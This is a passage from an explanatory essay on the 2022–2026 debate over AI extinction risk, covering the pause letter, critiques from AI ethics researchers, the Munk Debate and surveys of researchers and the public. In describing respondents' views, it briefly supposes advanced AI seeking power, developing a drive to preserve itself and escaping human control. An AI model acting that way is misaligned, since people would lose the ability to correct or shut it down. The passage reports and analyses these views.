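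In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Scott Alexander made a practical case for an alliance between the two camps, which would be quarrelling in public three months later. Users had already got the chatbot to explain how to cook methamphetamine and to produce racist slurs, despite OpenAI's efforts to prevent both. Alexander pointed out that people who wanted less racist AI and people who did not want AI to kill them had the same problem, because the leading companies could not control their own systems.

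### The pause letter

OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 open letter, responded with a far more forceful one, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose it if the companies did not agree quickly. Other AI research could continue.

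The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors to check that companies followed them. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large collections of computing power, liability for harm, public money for safety research and watermarks to identify AI-generated material.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories within a week, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* also lists Stuart Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and engineers from DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio signed too. The institute's page now gives a total of 31,810 signatories.

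According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, pranksters added early signatures for Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, and the institute then began to verify new names. LeCun had signed the organisers' 2015 letter, which called for research, but did not sign this one, which called for companies to pause AI development.

Even a real signature on the pause letter didn't always mean agreement with everything in it. Interviewers later asked 37 expert signatories why they had signed. Many had neither expected nor supported a pause, and most were not mainly worried about extinction. They thought companies were too quickly releasing systems that nobody understood, and they hoped a famous letter would give cautious developers an excuse to slow down and politicians a reason to act. The 37 were volunteers, and their answers can't represent everyone who signed.

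### The reply from Gebru and colleagues

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper behind Gebru's departure from Google, was the first work the letter cited for its claim that AI could pose profound risks. Gebru had written it with the linguist Emily Bender and others, and its title describes language models as programs that string together likely words without understanding them. Its authors criticised the letter. Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

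On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) said in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter* that the letter ignored three kinds of harm: companies exploited workers and took people's data to build their products; synthetic text and images were spreading, repeating old prejudices and making it harder to know what was true; and power was becoming concentrated among a few people. They called the talk of "powerful digital minds" hype that helped the companies by encouraging people to trust chatbots and to blame the machine rather than the people who built it.

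Their main demand was transparency. They wanted companies to be required to tell people when material is synthetic, disclose how they built a model and what data they trained it on, and answer for what it produces. They also wanted people already affected to have a say, including artists, gig workers and workers traumatized by filtering a model's worst output.

The letter did address some present harms, so the charge that it addressed none was unfair. Its signatories asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and automate away people's jobs, and wrote that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. Gebru and colleagues agreed with that, and also supported the letter's demand for watermarks. But the letter did not mention data labellers or artists. Its signatories also mainly sought to change the pace of the race, while Gebru and colleagues wanted regulation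 to change what companies build and for whom.

### Hinton and the extinction statement

Geoffrey Hinton, then 75, left Google at the start of May. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports that he wanted to talk about the dangers without having to consider the effect on Google, and that he denied leaving to criticise the company, which he said had acted responsibly.

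Hinton had thought machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. He had also begun to suspect that AI systems might in some ways work better than the brain. He warned about fake pictures, lost jobs and criminals as well as superintelligence, so his resignation does not fit neatly into an account that divides the debate into two camps.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It had more than 350 signatories that day (Goudarzi, 2023).

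According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the statement's signatories included Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Russell signed with his co-author, Peter Norvig. Nobody from the leadership of Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, signed. The statement used the word "extinction", which the organisers of a 2015 letter on AI safety had avoided.

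People with different views could sign the extinction statement together partly because it gave no probability or date and asked for no law. Somebody who put the risk at 1% could sign beside somebody who put it at 50%, and an executive could sign while their company kept training larger models. The statement is strong evidence that respected experts took extinction seriously, but it does not show what they wanted done. It also does not show how many experts disagreed, since nobody had collected signatures for the opposite view.

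The signatories' employers made some readers suspicious. They asked why executives would sell a product they truly thought might kill everyone. One answer was that the executives expected others to build it anyway and trusted themselves more. Critics in AI ethics answered that fear was good for business. Bristow and colleagues list the benefits. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which attracts investors and staff. Executives can present themselves as the only people who understand the danger and help to write rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. Politicians who are busy with future machines may also leave today's copyright and privacy problems alone. Companies could gain all of these benefits even if every signatory was sincere.

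### Marc Andreessen's essay

A week later, on 6 June, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the technology investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, published "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay of nearly 7,000 words. He said on a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, as Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*.

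Andreessen saw the alarm about AI as a moral panic like those that follow every new technology. He divided the people spreading it into Baptists and bootleggers, after two groups that supported the American ban on alcohol. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited from selling illegal drink. In his analogy, the Baptists sincerely believe AI is dangerous, while the bootleggers take advantage of the panic (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The AI ethics critics said something similar about the executives who signed the extinction statement, although the critics wanted more regulation and Andreessen wanted less. Andreessen also had a financial interest, since heavy regulation would have cost his firm money.

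Andreessen (2023) went through the supposed risks of AI in turn, starting with whether it would kill us all. He wrote that people own and control AI like any other technology, and that it is not killer software that will "spring to life" and decide to murder everyone. Few safety advocates expected AI to do that, and Bostrom's argument about the paperclip machine didn't require it. Whether people will always control AI is in dispute, so Andreessen could not settle the matter by stating that they do.

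The essay mattered more for its political effect than for what it said about extinction. It gave a manifesto to accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible and see restraint as the greater danger. The economist Tyler Cowen had made a similar argument in March. Much of the public debate had been between people who worried about AI for different reasons, but now they faced well-funded opponents who thought they all worried too much.

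Häggström describes the result as an unhappy triangle of AI ethics, AI safety and accelerationism, in which any two camps can unite against the third. He would like ethics and safety to unite against the accelerationists, since both want companies to take more care. Torres groups safety with the accelerationists. The third pairing, AI ethics and accelerationism against safety, occurred onstage in Toronto sixteen days after Andreessen's essay.

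### The Munk Debate

The motion on 22 June was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) lists Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, as speaking in favour. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell (not Margaret Mitchell), a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it.

*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a useful summary of the arguments. Von Wendt openly sided with Bengio and Tegmark, and Bengio corrected one of his figures in the comments. The table follows his summary.

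| Question | Tegmark | Bengio | LeCun | Melanie Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is superhuman AI possible in the foreseeable future? | Yes | Yes, in 5 to 20 years | Yes, but important parts are missing | No |
| Would it seek power? | Yes | Yes | No, we will make it docile | No, AI has no will of its own |
| Could people use AI to cause an existential catastrophe? | Yes | Yes | No, the good side will have better AI | No, it will not make existing threats much worse |

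Tegmark and Bengio argued that nobody knew how to guarantee that a machine smarter than people would be safe, and that society could not prepare for a danger it refused to acknowledge. Bengio added that he had long thought such machines were far off, until ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind. Tegmark put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

LeCun replied that engineers would improve AI step by step and correct its faults, as they had with other technologies, rather than build a dangerous machine. He thought the risk was about as small as that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, and that too much caution would deprive people of AI's benefits. Melanie Mitchell called the scenarios science fiction and said they took attention from the harm AI was already doing. She argued that a truly superintelligent machine would be clever enough to understand what people wanted. Bostrom had already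 offered a reply to this argument in his orthogonality thesis.

LeCun and Melanie Mitchell were on the same side for incompatible reasons. LeCun expected superhuman AI and trusted engineers to control it, while Mitchell did not expect it. Later events have weakened her position more than his, because AI models now contribute to original mathematics, which makes it difficult to maintain that AI will stay below human level for a long time. LeCun's position depends on whether engineers can keep control as systems improve, which the debate could not settle.

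Before the speeches, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system then failed, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. Von Wendt first saw a result of 61% to 39%, but the final count was 64% to 36%. The side that gains support wins, so Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a win for the opponents on a three-point swing, although a clear majority still believed that AI was an existential threat.

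A three-point swing is too small to mean much, especially since nobody outside the organization knows how many people answered the email. The 3% that Munk Debates (2023) announced as the share of the audience who had changed their opinions is the net change, and far more people could have switched in opposite directions. The audience had also bought tickets to a debate on AI, and "poses an existential threat" could mean anything from a remote possibility to a likely outcome.

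### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Melanie Mitchell's complaint about lost attention was the most common objection that summer. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent AI ethics researcher, called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday while AI posed risks today. But the worry predated ChatGPT. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 study, a humanities scholar remarked that superintelligence makes for vivid stories, but that this does not make it the greatest risk.

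The objection has more steps than its supporters usually spell out. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* considers several supposed effects of extinction talk, such as extra hype and investment. For each effect, a critic needs to show that it is real, that extinction talk caused it, and that it takes attention from present harms. The second step is often the weakest. ChatGPT impressed people, and that alone would explain why investors spent more on AI and others became more frightened of it.

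Attention to one danger also doesn't have to reduce attention to another. Häggström imagines two neighbouring fields. If their combined money and attention are fixed, whatever one gains the other loses. But if a warning about extinction makes people more interested in the dangers of AI generally, some of that interest may spill over to AI ethics, which could end up with more money and attention than before. Only evidence can show which effect is larger.

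Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on 10,800 people in three online experiments in 2024, with hypotheses registered in advance. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced for sex and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

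Three groups of participants read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as an existential risk, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in writing quality. All participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The third experiment included all three kinds of rating.

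The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines, in rating-scale points, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
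| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the figures for immediate harm is negative, though they should all be negative if extinction headlines distracted readers. In the second study, people who had read about extinction expected immediate harms to have a smaller impact, by 0.42 points out of ten, but that result just missed significance after the adjustment and did not recur in the larger third study. The other figures are positive, though most are too small to distinguish from chance. Participants in every group of the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

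Häggström cites a similar finding from a 2023 experiment by Friedrich, in which people who first read about AI safety became more willing to support work on AI ethics problems. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning organisations and a think tank, argue that extinction warnings have not produced lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, safety advocates may need to talk about the critics' subjects to win public support.

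The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make ordinary people stop caring about bias, but much weaker evidence about politics. Participants could give both dangers high ratings, while a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose between them. Reading five headlines in an online survey is also very different from following months of news coverage, and Hoes and Gilardi studied members of the public, not ministers or foundations. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which is more careful than the paper's title. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators as an open question.

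A study from December 2023, which Häggström also cites, looked at institutions. Its author worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety side than to the critics. He or she examined five kinds of evidence about what had happened to AI ethics since the spring:

- **Policies.** President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and elections. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November is evidence for the other side, because three of its four roundtables on risk were about subjects related to extinction.
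- **Searches.** Google users mostly searched for AI ethics researchers and organisations as often as before the extinction warnings, or more often. A statistical model suggested that interest in extinction had slightly reduced interest in copyright and slightly raised interest in Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero.
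- **Followers.** Leading AI ethics researchers gained followers on Twitter faster during and after the wave of warnings. Whittaker and Bender both had sudden jumps.
- **Funding.** The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. That is roughly four times as much per year. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.
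- **The environmental parallel.** Climate change may have taken attention from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. But rich countries had reduced their air pollution before they turned to the climate, and poor countries never forgot about it. The comparison doesn't settle the matter either way.

Most of this evidence goes against the distraction claim but can't refute it, because nobody can observe 2023 without the extinction warnings. ChatGPT made the public more interested in everything to do with AI, and AI ethics might have gained either more or less funding and support if the pause letter had never appeared. The search model was meant to separate the two influences, but it relied on assumptions that its author admitted were false. Foundations also take months to approve a grant, so the August awards may have been decided before the warnings. The study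 ended after less than a year, too soon to detect a slow change in which researchers governments consult or which subjects students choose.

Even proof that talk of extinction is a distraction would not show that people should stop talking about it, because that depends on whether the danger is real. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editors, makes the related argument that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. If the chance of extinction from AI is negligible, Whittaker is right that the attention belongs elsewhere, but if it is 5%, a summit with three roundtables on the subject doesn't seem excessive.

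## 2016–2026: what surveys of AI researchers and the public found

In a series of surveys by AI Impacts, the forecasting project that Katja Grace leads, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI has been roughly 5%, meaning that about half of them gave 5% or more. Safety advocates cite the figure to show that their worry is not a fringe one, while critics say it depends too much on how the questions are asked and who replies.

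### Four surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Grace and her colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 people replied, about 21%. The survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assigned probabilities to five possible long-run effects on humanity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median probabilities of 20% for extremely good, 25% for on balance good, 20% for neutral, 10% for on balance bad and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Half of respondents thought Good's argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right.

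The second survey, in 2022, had 738 respondents and a response rate of about 17%. The median respondent again gave an "extremely bad" outcome a 5% chance, and 48% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance.

The third survey took place in October 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI famous. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals and offered them $50 each. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Researchers now gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2047, down from 2060 in the previous survey. But the median probability they gave to an "extremely bad" outcome stayed at 5%, and the share giving it at least 10% fell to 38%. Part of that fall may come from the wider pool of authors, but there is no sign in these answers that ChatGPT made researchers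 more fearful.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the 2024 survey, in which more than half of the 1,580 respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparable. The increase from 2023 may be small, because that year's share ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the wording of the question.

Support for safety research has grown more clearly. In 2016, 47% of respondents wanted society to give it a higher priority, compared with 69% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. Respondents were judging priority relative to the present, and the field grew a great deal in those eight years, so the later respondents wanted an increase on a much larger base. Most of the rise came by 2022, and *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a separate survey of machine learning researchers, had already found 68%. It described AI safety as making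 systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which even someone worried only about driverless cars could support.

### What the 5% means

The 2023 survey had four questions about catastrophe. Everyone who finished it answered the first question in the table and one of the other three, chosen at random. In those three, the catastrophe was "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

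| Respondents gave the probability of | Median answer |
|---|---|
| high-level machine intelligence being "extremely bad" for humanity in the long run | 5% |
| future AI advances causing the catastrophe | 5% |
| future AI advances causing the catastrophe within 100 years | 5% |
| human inability to control advanced AI causing the catastrophe | 10% |

The last answer contradicts the second. Losing control of AI is only one way in which advances in AI could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, yet its median was twice as high. The 2022 survey produced the same contradiction. The words "inability to control" probably made people imagine a specific story, which seems more likely than an abstract possibility.

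The survey's questions about timing show a much larger effect. Researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave even odds that machines would be able to take over every occupation only by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the 69-year gap is hard to explain. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace defends the survey's methods, concedes that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable.

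Newspapers have also confused the median with the mean. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called 5% the mean, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean as 16.2% for the question about future AI advances. The two can differ this much because a few high answers raise the mean, and no answer can be below zero to offset them. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.3%. Four of the ten gave at least 10%, which is also close to the real share. A writer could accurately report these answers as "the typical researcher says 5%", "the average answer is 16%" or "four in ten say at least 10%", and can choose whichever sounds most or least alarming.

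Nor is the figure simply a probability of extinction. Permanent disempowerment counts too, and some respondents mentioned other outcomes when they explained their answers.

A more damaging possibility is that people write "5%" when they mean "very unlikely". Grace discusses an experiment in which the Forecasting Research Institute gave one group examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of extinction risk were lower by a factor of nearly a million. A reduction of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

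Grace replies that anybody who means one in a million and feels obliged to write a whole number will write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10%, 20% or 50%, which are unlikely to be attempts to say "almost never". The researchers who had thought most about the subject, and so had the most time to notice a mistake, gave similar or slightly higher answers. These are good replies for AI researchers, who use probabilities at work, but they are less convincing for members of the public.

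Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking about extinction at all promotes the idea. The effect can't be very large, since half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. Grace has never put much weight on the exact number, and she says in the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* that widespread belief in a "non-minuscule risk" is much more telling. That is about as much as the surveys can support, and it is enough to refute the claim that people who work on AI don't take the danger seriously.

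### Who replies

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not reply. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would overstate how worried researchers are. Paul Christiano, a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", estimated the size of this effect in the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the others, the 40% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction would correspond to only about 20% of those contacted. For example, if 18 of 100 researchers were worried, and 30% of the worried ones and 10% of the rest replied, there would be five or six worried replies and about eight others, so roughly 40% of respondents would be worried. Christiano thought a threefold difference was implausibly large, because the invitation described the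 subject only as progress in AI.

AI Impacts has evidence against the objection that researchers worried about AI were more likely to answer its 2023 survey. Of the people who answered any question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Only about 10% had a particular interest in the social effects of machines smarter than people, which limits how many safety researchers could have taken part. Women replied less often than men and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often, but they gave higher risks, so their absence would lower the survey's estimates of risk.

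The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought about the subject only a little or very little. This is the strongest evidence, since it means enthusiasts can't have produced the result. But it also casts slight doubt on the survey, because people who had hardly considered the question gave the same answer as everyone else. Some of them may have chosen 5% to mean "probably not".

This kind of bias is much worse in groups that gather because of the subject. In February 2026, 59 people answered a survey before a meeting on existential security, and their median answer was 25%. One commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the forum post that published the results, complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their beliefs, given them memos to read and then polled them. At a public event about AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer was between 40%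 and 60% before anyone had spoken.

### Probability and priority

A larger survey seems to contradict AI Impacts' findings. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers collected in June and July 2024 from 4,260 people who had published papers on AI. They objected to asking researchers for probabilities because they thought this concealed how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. Instead they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 replies into categories.

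Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology, and they cite the 3% to argue that speculative dangers get too much attention in AI safety.

The two surveys are compatible. Somebody can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is happening now and which they may be able to do something about. O'Donovan and colleagues measured what comes first to researchers' minds, and AI Impacts measured what they think when asked directly about extinction. The 3% also looks smaller than it should because the question allowed only one worry and O'Donovan's team sorted the replies into about 50 categories. No subject reached 11%, and the 4.5% figure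 for bias doesn't mean that the other researchers are unconcerned about it.

O'Donovan and colleagues' survey had a lower response rate than Grace's 2023 survey. The team emailed 99,516 authors, of whom 7,595 started the survey, and the analysis uses 4,260 responses. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started, while Grace puts it at 4%, which counts only the responses analyzed. The survey still shows convincingly that few AI researchers are pessimistic about AI, as 87% of respondents thought its benefits outweighed or balanced the risks and only 9% thought the risks were greater.

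### Does unfamiliarity explain the scepticism?

Some safety advocates suspect that sceptical researchers have never read the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference. About 10% replied, and the final sample was 111. Two thirds were academics, and at most ten were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship in Cambridge where Field did the work.

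Field asked respondents whether they agreed with nine statements and found that their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Many respondents held some views from each cluster.

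Safety advocates quote the result that 77% or 78% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In the same survey, 43% said that such risks were generally overstated. These shares add up to about 120%, so at least around a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, and the majority that advocates quote includes many sceptics. A person can hold both views, just as a doctor may think that newspapers exaggerate the danger of a new virus and still want colleagues to study it.

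Most respondents didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Although Bostrom's book had made instrumental convergence one of the two foundations of the debate, 63% of all respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, a figure that Field's abstract mistakenly gives as the share who had heard of it at all. Scalable oversight, one of the five problems illustrated with the cleaning robot, was known at most by name to 58%.

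Respondents who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it.

The evidence for that is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% (0.23²) of the variation in answers. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people who find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. Similarly, people who know what a rising sign is probably take astrology more seriously than people who don't, but astronomers wouldn't conclude that they need to learn more about astrology. The safety researchers in the sample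 also strengthen the correlation, because they know the vocabulary from work and chose that work because they were worried.

Field also ran a small experiment that randomly assigned respondents one of four passages to read. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed in any group. Only 87 respondents reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and respondents could learn only a little from five minutes of reading. Still, if ignorance were the main obstacle, Russell's passage should have changed opinions more. Grace's respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median risk as everyone else, which also makes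 it unlikely that unfamiliarity explains much.

### Forecasters who argued for months

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade one another, with prizes for good forecasts and good arguments. About half were experts on particular dangers. The others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on questions about politics and economics that resolve within a year or two. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the two groups on AI, and by the end the median superforecaster put the chance of it causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

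In 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people sceptical of the danger and 11 worried about it. For eight weeks they read each other's material, talked to experts and looked for cruxes, or questions whose answers would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

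The sceptics and the worried group disagreed mostly about how fast the world can change. The sceptics thought that extraordinary claims need a great deal of evidence and that people would have time to respond. The worried group thought that machines more capable than people would be so unlike earlier inventions that history was a poor guide. Misunderstanding did not explain the disagreement, since each group could describe the other's position well. They disagreed little about the next few years, so no event before 2030 seemed likely to settle the matter. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a broad class of very bad outcomes from AI about a 30% chance, and the worried group gave it about 40%.

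AI has since improved faster than the sceptics expected. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025. The sceptics could still be right that AI will stay under control, but a forecast of 0.38% depends partly on the belief that dangerous AI is far away.

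The institute now runs a standing panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median member gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Alpöge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude about a year later. A 60% chance over 15 years is about 6% a year if spread evenly. One early success proves little by itself, but the panel's forecast erred in the same way as the tournament's. Nearly all of the panel's forecasts were also far more conservative than the warnings of the people who run AI companies.

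The panel's best-known result came from a confusing question. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, said that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would outperform any software engineer and compress years of research into days, and a 28% chance of slow progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) points out that the survey had instead asked what percentage of panel members would choose each description at the end of 2030. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, but who expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 20% for "rapid". The institute corrected its wording.

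### What the public thinks

The public is more pessimistic about AI than the experts are, but the two groups have similar concerns about regulation. In 2025 the Pew Research Center published a comparison of 1,013 American AI experts with a sample of American adults. Of the experts, 56% thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, against 17% of the public. Some 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39% of the experts. Yet 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would regulate it too much. O'Donovan and colleagues cite similar figures for Britain, where 36% of the public but fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives. Both British groups put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at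 the top of their lists of harms.

Most Americans now think AI is moving too fast. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from Fox News, CBS News, Quinnipiac University, AP-NORC and The Economist. Each percentage is the share of respondents who chose the answer in the second column.

| Poll (2026) | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
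|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | Companies should slow down or stop | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Companies should slow down or stop until someone can evaluate safety | 77% | Not published | Not published |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
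| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

The lowest and highest figures come from polls about a week apart. A week of news is unlikely to explain the 22-point gap, even though a researcher's public resignation had put AI risk in the headlines in September. The wording probably explains more. Quinnipiac added "until their safety can be evaluated" to the options of stopping and slowing down, which gave people a sensible reason to choose them, and gave no reason for the others. CBS gave no reasons. Support for stopping altogether was 30% in the Quinnipiac poll and 12% in the CBS poll, so a campaigner who says that nearly a third of Americans want to stop AI is relying heavily on Quinnipiac's wording. The January poll shows that a majority was already uneasy before the events of September.

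None of these five questions covers people's reasons for wanting AI to slow down. Walter, who thinks talk of extinction is science fiction but worries about office jobs and electricity bills, would have given the cautious answer to all five, and so would a parent who dislikes chatbots in schools. The polls are strong evidence that politicians could restrain AI without annoying most voters, but they can't show that most voters fear extinction.

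Researchers may be moving in the same direction. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier models, the most capable in existence. That is an opinion about policy, so comparing it with the 5% doesn't show that researchers have changed their minds about the odds.

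In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. A year earlier, YouGov had asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely. In the same poll, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control, and 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) asks why people who think AI is likely to destroy humanity carry on as before.

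One reason may be that the belief is weaker than it sounds. "Somewhat likely" is not tied to a number, so someone who puts the chance at 10% can tick it as honestly as someone who puts it at 60%. Respondents also risk nothing by ticking it, and many had probably never considered the question until YouGov asked it. Someone who expected to lose their job next year would probably save money or retrain, but one person can do little about extinction. The 53% is fair evidence that most Americans no longer find the idea absurd, but it does little to show that they believe it as firmly as they believe that AI will take jobs.

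## 2023 to summer 2026: the objection that AI safety is not a serious field

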